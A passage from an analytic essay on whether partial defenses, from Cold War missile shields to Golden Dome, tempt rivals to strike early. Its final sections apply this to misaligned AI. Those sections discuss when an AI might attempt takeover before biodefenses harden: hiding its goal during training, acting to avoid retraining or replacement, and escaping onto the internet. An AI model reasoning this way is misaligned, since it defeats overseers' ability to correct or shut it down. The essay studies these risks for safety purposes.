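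This partial defense would have been nearly complete against a small arsenal, and China might have seen it as preparation for an attack. According to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, told Johnson that the first Chinese missiles would be poorly protected, that the United States would know where they were, and that it could destroy them if it believed China was about to launch them. He was arguing that the United States did not need interceptors against China, but a country whose missiles could be destroyed before launch would have good reason to worry about American interceptors.

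McNamara also doubted that a thin system would stay thin. "Once you start you are pregnant," he said at the January meeting. After his September speech, *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial, quoted his warning about the "mad momentum" of new nuclear weapons and the pressure to expand Sentinel into a heavy defense against the Soviet Union.

### The treaty's terms

In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes Safeguard as a system with 12 planned sites, meant to stop an accidental Soviet launch or a small Chinese attack and to protect American missile fields. That August, the Senate split evenly over paying for it, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, hoped to trade limits on Safeguard for limits on Soviet offensive missiles.

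Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country promised not to build a nationwide missile defense. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and it restricted radars that could help either side prepare a nationwide system.

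In 1974 the two governments agreed to keep only one site each, which cut the limit to 100 interceptors per country. The Soviet Union kept its site defending Moscow, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which guarded missiles. Congress soon closed the Grand Forks site.

Strategic theory does not explain all of these terms. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would have made it easier to get Congress to fund Safeguard. But Soviet negotiators liked the idea. The Americans later asked for sites to protect missiles as well, although Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for them.

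### How much the fear of a first strike mattered

The fear of a first strike is the only motive behind the treaty that supports the comparison with biodefenses. If governments gave up missile defenses because they were expensive and unreliable, or because the other side would build more missiles, their decision is little evidence that a half-built defense gives anyone a reason to attack early.

The official reason for limiting defenses was to slow the arms race. Kissinger told Congress in June 1972 that the treaty's limits on defenses would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. The science advisers at Johnson's meeting in January 1967 had also worried about an arms race. George Kistiakowsky expected a defense to speed it up and destroy any hope of arms control. Wiesner thought each side would build more weapons than it needed to overcome the other's defense, so a war would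 kill more people than if neither side had a defense.

Poor performance mattered too. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, reported that three panels had reviewed the issue and that an effective defense was not feasible. In Congress, doubts about the technology added to concerns about the arms race and the power of the defense industry. In 1970 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognized that an attacker could saturate the defense or exhaust its interceptors.

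The fear of a first strike was part of the arms-race argument. McNamara expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles because its leaders would see that they were losing the ability to retaliate against an American attack. Soviet leaders had some reason for suspicion. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate against an American first strike. He also wondered whether an American president would stand as firm in a crisis if he faced heavier retaliation.

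None of these officials seems to have expected a Soviet attack in response to an American defense. McNamara wrote that such a defense would not further decrease the risk of attack, a much weaker claim than saying it would increase the risk. In the notes of the December and January meetings, nobody warns that Soviet leaders might strike before Nike-X was ready. Kistiakowsky came closest when he said that deploying a missile defense amounted to preparing for nuclear war, but he then described an arms race as the consequence. Schelling had published his work on surprise attack years earlier, so the idea was available to them. They presumably thought the Soviet Union would much rather buy missiles than start a war it could not survive.

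### The case for defending cities

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, thought McNamara had the priorities wrong. In *The Case for Missile Defense*, a 1969 article in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the United States should care more about keeping Americans alive than about being able to kill Russians. He thought two governments that wanted to survive could avoid an arms race by restraining their offensive weapons and letting their defenses grow. Brennan later popularised the acronym MAD to disparage the strategy of mutual assured destruction.

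His argument is strong if deterrence might fail. A country that leaves its cities undefended is betting that no accident, rebellion or misjudgment will ever start a nuclear war. If one does, even a mediocre defense might save lives. Kosygin's comments in London also suggested that Soviet leaders did not see defenses as inherently hostile.

Brennan's supporters could also question the economics. Time's *The ABM* noted that some experts rejected the assumption that an attacker could always offset a defense cheaply and easily, and McNamara's own figures show that whether it could depended on how much damage Soviet leaders wanted to threaten. Brennan was less convincing in expecting the two sides to restrain their offensive weapons. Each would have had to do so while the other was building its defense, and a government that feared losing its deterrent might reasonably refuse.

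Recent advocates have paid more attention to small attacks. In 2023 a bipartisan commission on US nuclear strategy recommended defenses that could defeat "coercive" attacks by Russia and China, which are limited strikes intended to frighten the United States into backing down. Such a defense would still leave the country open to a full attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious shield against missiles from any country, including the largest nuclear powers.

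### From withdrawal to Golden Dome

In the 1980s the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty to permit the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the Clinton administration later restored the stricter reading. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended in June 2002. His administration called it a relic of the Cold War and pointed to the missiles that North Korea and Iraq might someday acquire. The United States later put 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. That was fewer than the treaty had allowed at one site, but they were meant to defend the whole country, which the treaty had prohibited.

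Trump's Golden Dome program adds interceptors in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, set out his priorities that September. The first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against attacks by countries such as North Korea and surprise attacks on American leaders. The second, due in 2035, would depend on new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

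The first stage would protect leaders from a surprise attack, which makes retaliation more certain, so it would encourage an American first strike less than a shield over the cities would. The defenses that the 1972 treaty allowed around the capitals had a similar purpose. But foreign governments cannot be sure that the program will stop at the first stage.

The cost is also in dispute. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and judged that Russia or China could still overwhelm it and hit some targets. Guetlein says his program will cost $185 billion over ten years. Twelve contractors passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors in the summer of 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. By 1 December, the Pentagon had excluded SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the interceptor competition,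 according to Militarnyi's *Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition* (2026).

Russia responded mildly at first to the US Golden Dome plan. TRT World's *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation* quotes the Kremlin's spokesman calling it a "sovereign matter" for the United States in May 2025, when few details existed. China objected at once, saying the system had offensive implications and could start an arms race in space. By January 2026 a senior Russian official, Dmitry Medvedev, was calling it "highly provocative", according to Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump’s Golden Dome as 'provocative'*.

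In a joint statement in May 2026, China and Russia called Golden Dome an "obvious threat to strategic stability" (Reuters, *US ‘Golden Dome’ plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia*, 2026). They objected to its aim of destroying missiles before launch as well as in flight, and condemned countries that prepared for strikes to "decapitate and disarm the enemy". These objections resemble the old fear that a shield would stop whatever survived a first strike. But the statement was diplomatic and included other complaints, so it is weak evidence of what Russian and Chinese planners expect.

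### More weapons, but no early attack

The best-documented reaction to a missile defense is the American response to the Soviet system around Moscow. By 1966 the United States had spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other ways of getting past Soviet defenses. McNamara was also preparing to put three warheads on each new Minuteman missile and to build Poseidon, a new submarine missile. He justified these weapons partly as insurance against a much larger Soviet defense, although he thought the existing one was nearly useless. He told the Joint Chiefs at Austin, "We have over-reacted."

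At the same meeting, Wheeler described something closer to the situation of a rival whose weapons are losing their effect. He warned that the Soviet interceptors and new missiles together could reduce America's ability to retaliate and its "first-strike capability". He proposed an American missile defense in response, and nobody at the meeting suggested using American missiles before they became less effective.

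The prediction that missile defenses would lead to more weapons has a mixed record. Neither superpower built a nationwide defense after 1972, yet both kept adding warheads, and the Soviet Union's strategic arsenal grew several times over by the mid-1980s. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, American and Russian deployed arsenals shrank for years under other agreements. Arms racing clearly had causes other than missile defense.

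Russia did develop new kinds of weapons. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) points out that Vladimir Putin presented the new delivery systems he announced in 2018 as a direct response to the American withdrawal. Putin may have wanted some of these weapons anyway and used the withdrawal as an excuse. But several of them, including a manoeuvrable gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, make most sense against an opponent with missile defenses.

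Nuclear arsenals may now grow as well. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and Lamb and Grego warn that Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its existing missiles. China is reportedly expanding its arsenal. Lamb and Grego argue that rivals respond to what a defense might become as well as to what it can do now, so even a system that never works could provoke them. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) similarly warns that missile defense could lead to an arms race without providing the promised protection.

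No country has attacked another with nuclear weapons to preempt a missile defense, but this is limited evidence that such defenses don't encourage a first strike. A Soviet attack on the United States would have brought devastating retaliation whether or not Nike-X was finished. China was much weaker in 1967, when the United States announced a defense aimed mainly at it, but it could not have struck early because it had no missile that could reach the United States until about 1980.

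## The danger while a defense is being built

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative long before anyone knew how to build it. Two days after his speech of 23 March 1983, he ordered a long-term research program whose ultimate goal was to eliminate the threat from nuclear ballistic missiles (Reagan Library, 1983). The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (May 1985) still described the program as research into whether advanced defenses could do this.

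A Soviet leader who took the goal seriously had years, perhaps decades, in which his missiles would still work. Even if he was quite sure that the United States was not about to attack, he might have wondered whether to act preventively, before his missiles lost their value.

### Why governments may fail to make a deal

Political scientists have studied the preventive motive mostly in ordinary wars. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight at all. War is expensive, so two governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If each expects a war over a province to leave it with about half, they can split the province and avoid the expense of war.

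One reason two sides may fail to reach a bargain that would suit them both is a commitment problem. One of them will have good reason to break the bargain after growing stronger. A rising country may sincerely offer to treat its neighbor gently for fifty years if the neighbor leaves it alone now. But no court can hold it to that offer, and the neighbor knows that a stronger country will ask for more.

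Fearon points out that the neighbor can fear the peace it will have to accept later even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian leaders thought that pressure might break up their empire. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

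Soviet leaders in the 1980s could have reasoned the same way about an American shield. Even if they believed no president would launch a first strike, they might have expected to lose every later dispute over Berlin or the Middle East, because the United States could threaten war at much less risk to itself.

### How large the shift has to be

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell worked out when a shift in power makes fighting rational. Suppose two countries dispute territory that yields 100 a year. The rising country has a 40 percent chance of winning a war now and will have a 70 percent chance from next year on. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the territory's value, so the winner would get 80 a year and the loser nothing.

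If the declining country attacks now, it has a 60 percent chance of getting 80 a year, which is worth 48. If it waits, its neighbor will expect 56 a year from a war and will accept no less in a settlement. That leaves at most 44 for the declining country, so it does better to attack.

This is a bad result for both. An even split would give each 50 a year, while a war now is worth 48 to one and 32 to the other. But by next year the rising country could get 56 by fighting, so an agreement that gave it 50 would not last.

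Powell's condition for war, when both countries care about the future almost as much as the present, is

*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

where *D* is the increase in the rising country's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the territory's value that war destroys. In this example, *D* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2. The left side is the shift in power, which costs the declining country 24 a year in what it could expect from a war. The right side is what the two countries together would save by staying at peace, which is 20 a year. The shift is larger, so they fight. If the rising country's chance of winning were going to reach only 60 percent, the shift would be worth 16, and the declining country would keep the peace and get 52.

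The speed of the shift matters too, because the rising country can make concessions while it is weak. It could hand over the whole 100 this year. Suppose the declining country values each year's income 5 percent less than the previous year's. Then 100 this year and 44 a year afterward is worth about the same to it as a steady 46.8 a year, which is still less than 48. But if the same shift took three years instead of one, the rising country could hand over the whole 100 in each of those years. The declining country would accept that offer, which is worth about 52 a year.

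Powell shows that surprise attacks can follow the same logic. A country that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the condition holds when a country's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it strikes second. A partial missile defense can create both kinds of pressure because it makes a first strike more valuable now and retaliation less effective later.

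### Why nuclear powers have usually waited

Powell's condition is very hard to meet in a nuclear war. If war destroys a third of what the two sides are fighting over, the rising country's chance of winning has to jump by more than 50 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no jump is large enough, because a chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points. A Soviet government that expected to lose most of its cities had no reason to start a war over a missile defense that might work in twenty years.

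The declining country can also build more weapons. Powell admits in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and that a government can often offset part of such a shift by spending more on arms. The superpowers did this with decoys and extra warheads.

Powell describes a separate route to war, though, in which a country finds it cheaper to try to remove a threat than to keep deterring it forever. A government that gets 50 a year in peace but must spend 15 of it on weapons keeps only 35, so it may prefer a war that promises 40 a year with no further need for the weapons. This again depends on the war leaving something worth having.

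So the preventive motive is strongest for a rival that could attack with little loss to itself, and it is also strong for one that thinks war is coming anyway. In the example, a declining country that is certain of war compares a 60 percent chance of winning 80 a year now with a 30 percent chance later. The destruction is the same either way, so it is no longer a reason to hold back, and any decline is a reason to attack early.

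### The 1986 study of the transition

In their 1986 study, Kent and DeValk asked whether the superpowers could move from no nationwide defenses to nearly perfect ones without passing through a period when either would be strongly tempted to strike. Kent explains how they set up the problem in his memoir for RAND. Nobody had a detailed design for the defenses, though many people expected satellites carrying interceptors. Kent and DeValk gave each country's defense a single number, its "defense potential," which is how many warheads it could subtract from an attack, without asking whether such satellites would work. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would build its own defenses, an assumption Kent later called "most dubious."

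In one of their cases, the United States has 2,000 warheads on land-based missiles and 3,000 on submarines at sea, while the Soviet Union has 6,000 on land and 1,000 at sea. The Soviet Union has 5,000 warheads accurate enough to attack missile silos, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying one. The United States has only 1,500, each with a 40 percent chance. Each country's defenses can stop 3,800 warheads.

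| | United States strikes first | Soviet Union strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate warheads fired at silos | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Those that get through the defense | 0 | 1,200 |
| Warheads the victim has left on land | 6,000 | 800 |
| Warheads the victim has at sea | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Warheads in the retaliation | 7,000 | 3,800 |
| Those that get through the attacker's defense | 3,200 | 0 |

In this case, if the United States and the Soviet Union had equal defenses, only the Soviet Union would have conditional survival, meaning that it could escape retaliation from missiles by striking first.

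With the American defense fixed at 3,800, Soviet conditional survival begins when the Soviet defense can stop the 3,800 warheads the United States would have left after a first strike. It ends when the defense can stop all 5,000 American warheads, because the Soviet Union would then be safe whoever struck first. The gap is 1,200 warheads, the number a first strike would destroy. If the United States moved all its land-based warheads where no attacker could find them, the gap would close. If Soviet weapons became accurate enough to destroy all 2,000 land-based warheads, it would widen to 2,000.

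Kent and DeValk's main finding was that the United States could reach assured survival without a period in which either side had a great incentive to strike first, if both countries kept their existing missile forces and had defenses that were hard to destroy. They thought a stable transition would be less likely if the defenses were vulnerable to attack, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy hardened targets without better protecting their own forces.

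Vulnerable defenses are dangerous because an attacker can disable the victim's defense and keep its own. Suppose the United States could disable the Soviet defense at the start of a war. The 1,500 accurate American warheads would then destroy roughly 40 percent of the Soviet silos. If the Soviet warheads are spread evenly among the silos, only about 700 would get through in retaliation, instead of 3,200. This would give an American president a considerable incentive to strike first where there had been little before.

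### A safe path that one side might refuse

The study found a safe but awkward path. Because Soviet warheads were more accurate, the United States would have had to build its defenses nearly twice as fast to avoid the zone of Soviet conditional survival. It would also have had to rely heavily on its bombers.

Suppose the United States builds its missile defense at exactly twice the Soviet rate. When the American defense can stop 5,000 warheads and the Soviet one can stop 2,500, neither country gains much from a first strike. If the United States attacks, 2,000 Soviet warheads get through in return, and if the Soviet Union attacks, 2,500 American ones do. But once the American defense can stop 7,000 warheads, the United States is safe from Soviet missiles, while the Soviet defense can stop only 3,500 and 1,500 American warheads can still get through.

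Soviet planners could have foreseen this years ahead. Kent and DeValk's measure compares only striking first with striking second, whereas the declining country Fearon describes compares fighting this year with living with what comes later. For the Soviet Union, the later years on this path look bad.

Even if the United States had added interceptors at the same pace every year, most of the loss of Soviet deterrence would have come near the end, and it could have been abrupt. Kent estimated that 2,000 warheads would destroy about 80 percent of what the United States valued. A defense able to stop 5,000 of the 7,000 Soviet warheads would therefore still leave the country open to that much damage. Stopping the other 2,000 would reduce the damage from 80 percent to nothing. A rival might wait calmly through most of the construction and then face the kind of rapid shift in power that Powell considers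 dangerous.

Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative replied, fairly, that the existing balance was dangerous too. The Heritage Foundation argued that relationships that looked stable in peacetime might become unstable in an extreme crisis, when fear would replace calculation, and it blamed this on the absence of defenses. The risk of a transition has to be weighed against the risk of keeping the existing balance, and Kent and DeValk's study did not compare the two.

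The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* urged the government to set near-term deployment goals immediately rather than let uncertainty about long-term technology stop it from acting. Speed might help if the builder could finish before the rival could respond. Otherwise, Powell's model suggests that speed could hurt, because a slower shift gives the two sides more time to placate each other with concessions.

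### Nitze's two tests

In February 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to the Reagan administration, proposed two tests for a missile defense. It had to be able to survive a preemptive attack, because otherwise, he said, the defenses "would themselves be tempting targets". It also had to have a cost-exchange ratio above 1, meaning that adding protection was cheaper than adding missiles to overcome it.

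Nitze's first test deals with one of the dangers that Kent and DeValk identified a year later, and the second, the cost test, deals with the arms race. But a defense that passes the cost test may strengthen the motive for preventive war. A rival that can cheaply overwhelm a shield has no need to go to war before it is finished. If the shield is cheaper to extend than to overcome, the rival loses that option and must accept its decline, negotiate or act early. The defense most likely to discourage an arms race therefore also gives a rival the most reason to consider preventive war. That motive can still be weak, because war may do the rival too much harm, but Nitze's tests do not remove it.

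Nitze relied on negotiation for that. Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* describes him as the main author of a four-sentence "strategic concept" that called for ten years of deep cuts in nuclear arms, followed by a transition to non-nuclear defenses. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that he presented the plan in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, and that its ultimate aim was to eliminate all nuclear arms. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, says that some officials in his own government suspected he wanted to trade away the defense program for an arms agreement.

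If both sides built defenses together under an agreement, neither would fall far behind, but such an agreement was hard to reach. Kenneth Dam, the Deputy Secretary of State, wrote in a private note that February that the administration had not worked out how to reconcile its defense program with deep cuts in missiles. He also recorded the Soviet Union's position that it would have to build up its intercontinental missiles if the program went ahead. This threat of an arms race suggests that Soviet leaders still thought they could overcome an American defense.

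Fearon notes that a rising country can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, because doing so may save it from attack. European powers once did something similar when they gained territory, by letting their rivals gain some too. Reagan offered to share his missile defense technology with the Soviet Union. When he repeated the offer at a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take it seriously, because the United States would not even share milking machines. Reagan may well have meant it, but he would have left office years before there was anything to share, and Soviet leaders could not count on his successors to keep the promise.

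### Attacks on weapons programs

Governments have often considered attacking another country to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1954 a study group working for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to bring on a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to seriously threaten the United States. Korhonen (2013) describes the briefing in *MAD with aliens?*, a paper that applies Cold War history to the question of whether extraterrestrial civilizations would attack each other out of fear. Another study from the period called people who preferred to rely on retaliation "pseudo-moralist".

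The planners reasoned that war would come sooner or later and would be worse later. Korhonen considers this mathematically sound, because a risk that never goes away must eventually produce a war. But the risk can shrink. If the chance of war is 1 percent this year and halves every year after that, the total chance never exceeds about 2 percent. An American government that started a war in 1954 would have caused a certain disaster to prevent one that, as it turned out, did not happen.

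Eisenhower did not adopt the plan. Korhonen mentions moral doubts, even among generals, and the obvious political difficulties. The plan also carried a practical risk after 1949, because the Soviet Union had the bomb. Some of its weapons would probably have got through, and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the program, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Some officials doubted that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power much. If they were right, the change was too small to justify a war.

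On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad that Israeli leaders believed would help Iraq build bombs. They expected a large shift in power and could try to prevent it with a single air raid on a country that had no nuclear weapons. Israel lost no aircraft. Iraq then started a larger nuclear weapons program in secret, so the raid may have delayed Iraq less than it appeared to. Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and in 2025 both Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

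These cases fit Powell's condition fairly well. The governments that attacked thought the danger was large and expected to lose little by attacking, while the United States held back when it expected a major war or thought the danger was smaller.

### Attacks on defenses

Countries have also attacked defenses to stop their completion, but the clear examples come from wars already under way. By early 1970, Israel and Egypt had been fighting across the Suez Canal for months, and Israeli aircraft could bomb Egypt with little resistance. Egypt was building sites near the canal for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, which threatened to end that advantage, so Israel repeatedly bombed the sites. Egypt kept building, and by the end of that summer it had missiles close to the canal. Three years later, Egyptian troops crossed the canal under the missiles' protection.

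This is a nearly pure case of the preventive motive. Israel had a weapon that worked, saw that a defense would soon make it less effective, and used the weapon to attack the defense. It did not have to weigh the consequences of starting a war, because it was already in one. Israel also had reason to fear what Egypt would do once the defense protected it, as the crossing in 1973 showed.

The United States, by contrast, left a half-built defense in North Vietnam alone for several months, even though it was already fighting there. American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the first Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile sites near Hanoi in the spring of 1965, before they were ready. Washington did not let its pilots attack them, partly because it feared that killing Soviet technicians would lead to a larger war. It allowed attacks only after a missile shot down an American plane in July.

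In peacetime, rivals have tended to protest or threaten. Thucydides describes an ancient example. After the Persians left in 479 BC, Sparta asked the Athenians not to rebuild their city walls. The Athenian leader Themistocles went to Sparta and stalled while everyone in Athens worked on the walls until they were high enough to defend. The Spartans were annoyed but did not attack. Themistocles evidently thought the danger was greatest while the walls were low, so he hid the work and hurried it.

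The most explicit recent threat came in May 2012, when General Nikolai Makarov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, said that Russia might strike planned missile defense sites in Europe preemptively if the situation worsened. The United States opened sites in Romania in 2016 and Poland in 2024, and Russia attacked neither before it opened. Neither superpower attacked the other's larger missile defense systems while they were being built, and neither is known to have come close.

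### How much a small record can show

No missile defense program has yet provoked a preventive attack, but there have been too few programs to show that they don't provoke such attacks. Suppose we count five major ones: the Soviet system around Moscow, the American systems of the 1960s and 1970s, the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American interceptors deployed after 2002, and Golden Dome. Even if each had carried a one-in-five chance of provoking an attack, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none did.

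The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because none of the five has come close to eliminating another superpower's ability to retaliate. The Moscow system had at most 100 interceptors under the treaty, and the Strategic Defense Initiative never deployed any. Rivals risked a large loss of power, but the risk was usually distant and they had time to build more missiles. Their restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it expected to lose its deterrent within a year.

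The record supports the view that announcing a defense, or building a small part of one, does not usually lead a rival to attack if that rival would suffer terribly in a war. This counts against some versions of the argument about partial defenses, which make an early attack sound almost automatic.

The contrast with weapons programs is harder to interpret. Governments may attack reactors and leave missile shields alone because reactors lead to weapons and shields don't. Or the shields may have been safe because the countries that built the big ones had large nuclear arsenals, while Iraq and Syria, whose reactors were attacked, had none. To separate these explanations, we would need a case in which a weak country built a defense in peacetime against a strong rival that could easily attack it. Egypt in 1970 comes closest, and Israel did attack, although the two countries were already fighting.

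## When a misaligned AI would gain by acting early

Biodefenses would give a misaligned AI a reason to hurry only if all of the following were true:

1. The system wants to take over and weighs its chances before it acts.
2. A pandemic would add materially to those chances.
3. Hardening will lower its chances later.
4. The system knows this.
5. An early attempt is feasible.

A system that could attempt a takeover soon would probably have routes to power besides a pathogen, so good evidence for the fifth premise tends to weaken the second.

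### A system that weighs its chances

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what the first premise requires in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. The system has to make and carry out long plans, and know enough about the world to see a route to takeover. It also has to care about results far enough in the future. An AI that only wants to bring someone coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. Finally, the system has to expect a takeover attempt to turn out better than its best peaceful option, given the chance of failure, how bad failure would be and anything it would dislike doing on the way.

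Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk could skip much of this analysis because they assumed an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. An AI with a 10 percent chance of success has to consider what happens if it fails, which one with a 99 percent chance can almost ignore.

A real system might not calculate this carefully. One commenter on Ben Millwood's online post about why an AI might not wait expected the first systems capable of takeover to vary, with some breaking out early even if that was irrational and others waiting too long. Another replied that any system with more than about a 5 percent chance of success would probably reason quite well, and that the reckless attempts would come from weaker ones. The first commenter wasn't fully persuaded, arguing that a system could be good at predicting the world but bad at thinking about its own values and future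 selves, because its training might never have rewarded thinking about them.

Biodefenses can't hurry a system that attacks on impulse. They only make its attack less likely to work.

### How much a pandemic would add

Thomas Larsen, a forecaster who co-wrote AI 2027, the scenario Buterin criticised, has tried to put a number on the second premise. He estimated that total existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, would fall by about 8 percentage points if people prepared so well that the risk of a biological catastrophe was close to zero. He called his numbers rough and expected further debate to shift them.

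He began with the familiar objection that an AI would make itself smarter until it found another route. He found this persuasive but incomplete, because a misaligned AI has its own alignment problem. The smarter system it builds might not share its goals.

He considered three possibilities for the time when AIs contribute more to AI research than people do. A misaligned AI's successors might share its goals, have different goals but strike a deal with it, or do neither. He put the odds at 1 to 1 to 3. By his estimate, then, there is a 60% chance that the AI can't safely rely on a smarter successor and may have to act before one exists.

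Larsen guessed that about a quarter of the takeover risk would disappear if no AI made an attempt before AIs could match top human experts at nearly all mental work. He gave the biological route about a third of the risk from these early attempts, ahead of political manipulation, a robot uprising and exotic technology. He put the overall chance of an AI takeover at around 70 percent. Multiplying these gives

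1/4 × 1/3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.06

and he added about 2 percentage points for later AIs that might use the same route. Much depends on the 70 percent. Someone who accepted every other step but put the chance of takeover at 10 percent would end up with roughly 1 percentage point.

One commenter replied that the political route looks easier for an AI than starting a pandemic. An AI that used a pathogen would need time to prepare and the human followers that Greenblatt mentions. Governments might work out what had happened and attack those followers, or attack each other. An AI using politics would mainly need to persuade its company or government to trust it more than any future model. The same commenter asked why an AI that could run secretly for long enough to prepare a biological attack couldn't use that freedom to tamper with future models instead.

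The commenter also doubted that closing the biological route would remove all the risk attributed to it. Even an AI that couldn't improve itself could turn to its next-best plan. If that plan were half as likely to succeed, closing the biological route would remove only half of that risk.

Others in the discussion thought Larsen had overestimated how hard it would be for the AI to solve its own alignment problem. People might fail at alignment only because they put too little effort into it. One commenter supposed that the necessary ratio of safety work to other work might lie anywhere from 1:100 to 10:1, with each tenfold step equally likely. If people devote 3 percent of their effort to safety and fail, the required ratio must be higher. An AI willing to devote half its effort would then have about a 60 percent chance of succeeding. The commenter thought this might lower Larsen's 8 points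 to 2 or 3, although a 60 percent cut gives 3.2.

Larsen agreed that AIs would probably find this problem easier than people do, but said they would have to solve it secretly, because people could otherwise copy the solution or shut them down. The reply was that an AI's solution might be useless to people, and could be as simple as letting the AI go on learning.

Larsen's estimate is for complete protection, so half-built biodefenses would remove less risk. His reasoning also suggests that the AIs most likely to use a pathogen expect their successors to have different goals. Those AIs already have a strong reason to act early, whatever people do about respirators.

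### Falling odds and early feasibility

A system's overall chances may rise despite hardening, as it gains robots, money and trust. The third premise must therefore mean that hardening will make its later chances lower than they would otherwise be.

In a January 2026 interview that Wiblin presents, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange considers faster work on defenses a more robust way to reduce biological risks from AI than controlling access to tools or putting safeguards on the models. He is mainly concerned with human attackers, but a filter works the same way whether a person or an AI released the pathogen.

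The AI would probably know about a large hardening program, since governments publish budgets and announce contracts. It would also have to believe the program would be finished and work. A government that promises 100 million respirators may deliver 10 million, and an AI that has read about past pandemics might expect such a shortfall.

Feasibility is harder to establish. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They told her that biological weapons are difficult to make and that near-term AI may change this less than people think. Moulange is more worried, because AI agents that can do more of the work without help would let more people attempt dangerous projects.

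Developers' own findings fall between these views. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Such tests measure what a model can do for a person who already has money and staff, whereas a misaligned AI would first have to obtain both. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the expert Manheim, who warns that neither "AI bio" nor biorisk "is one thing", so a result about one kind of system or attacker may not apply to another.

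Hardening can't prompt a misaligned AI to act earlier if no early attempt is feasible. The danger begins when the AI has a real but modest chance of success.

### Replacement and other reasons for haste

Millwood asks whether an AI with a hidden goal can wait to act without putting that goal at risk. He imagines a system that understands it is in training and earns high scores while concealing its goal. Further training could alter the goal by accident, because the system isn't rewarded for keeping it. Its developers might also apply a new alignment technique, or abandon the model because a competitor has released a better one or the board has fired the chief executive.

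People would hardly care if one unintelligible goal replaced another, but for the system it would be a catastrophe. Millwood therefore thinks the first serious attempt could come from a system that is still worse than people at many mental tasks. He suggests that such a system would decide when to act by comparing how fast its goal was decaying with how fast its chances were improving. He guesses that training poses a greater risk to a system than outside events, such as a company changing direction. But the system can do little about outside events, so they would keep some pressure on it to act even if it learned to protect its goal.

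An AI might learn to do that, but Millwood says the important question is whether it could do so before it was strong enough to attempt a takeover. It might also tolerate small changes to its goal, though these could add up, since each new version would care a little less about the original goal. One commenter thought AIs were unlikely to have fixed goals and so wouldn't rebel early to protect them.

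Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) adds that an opportunity has to arise soon enough for the system to care about it and bring enough power to be worth the trouble. An AI that escapes onto the internet while people still control the world may gain very little.

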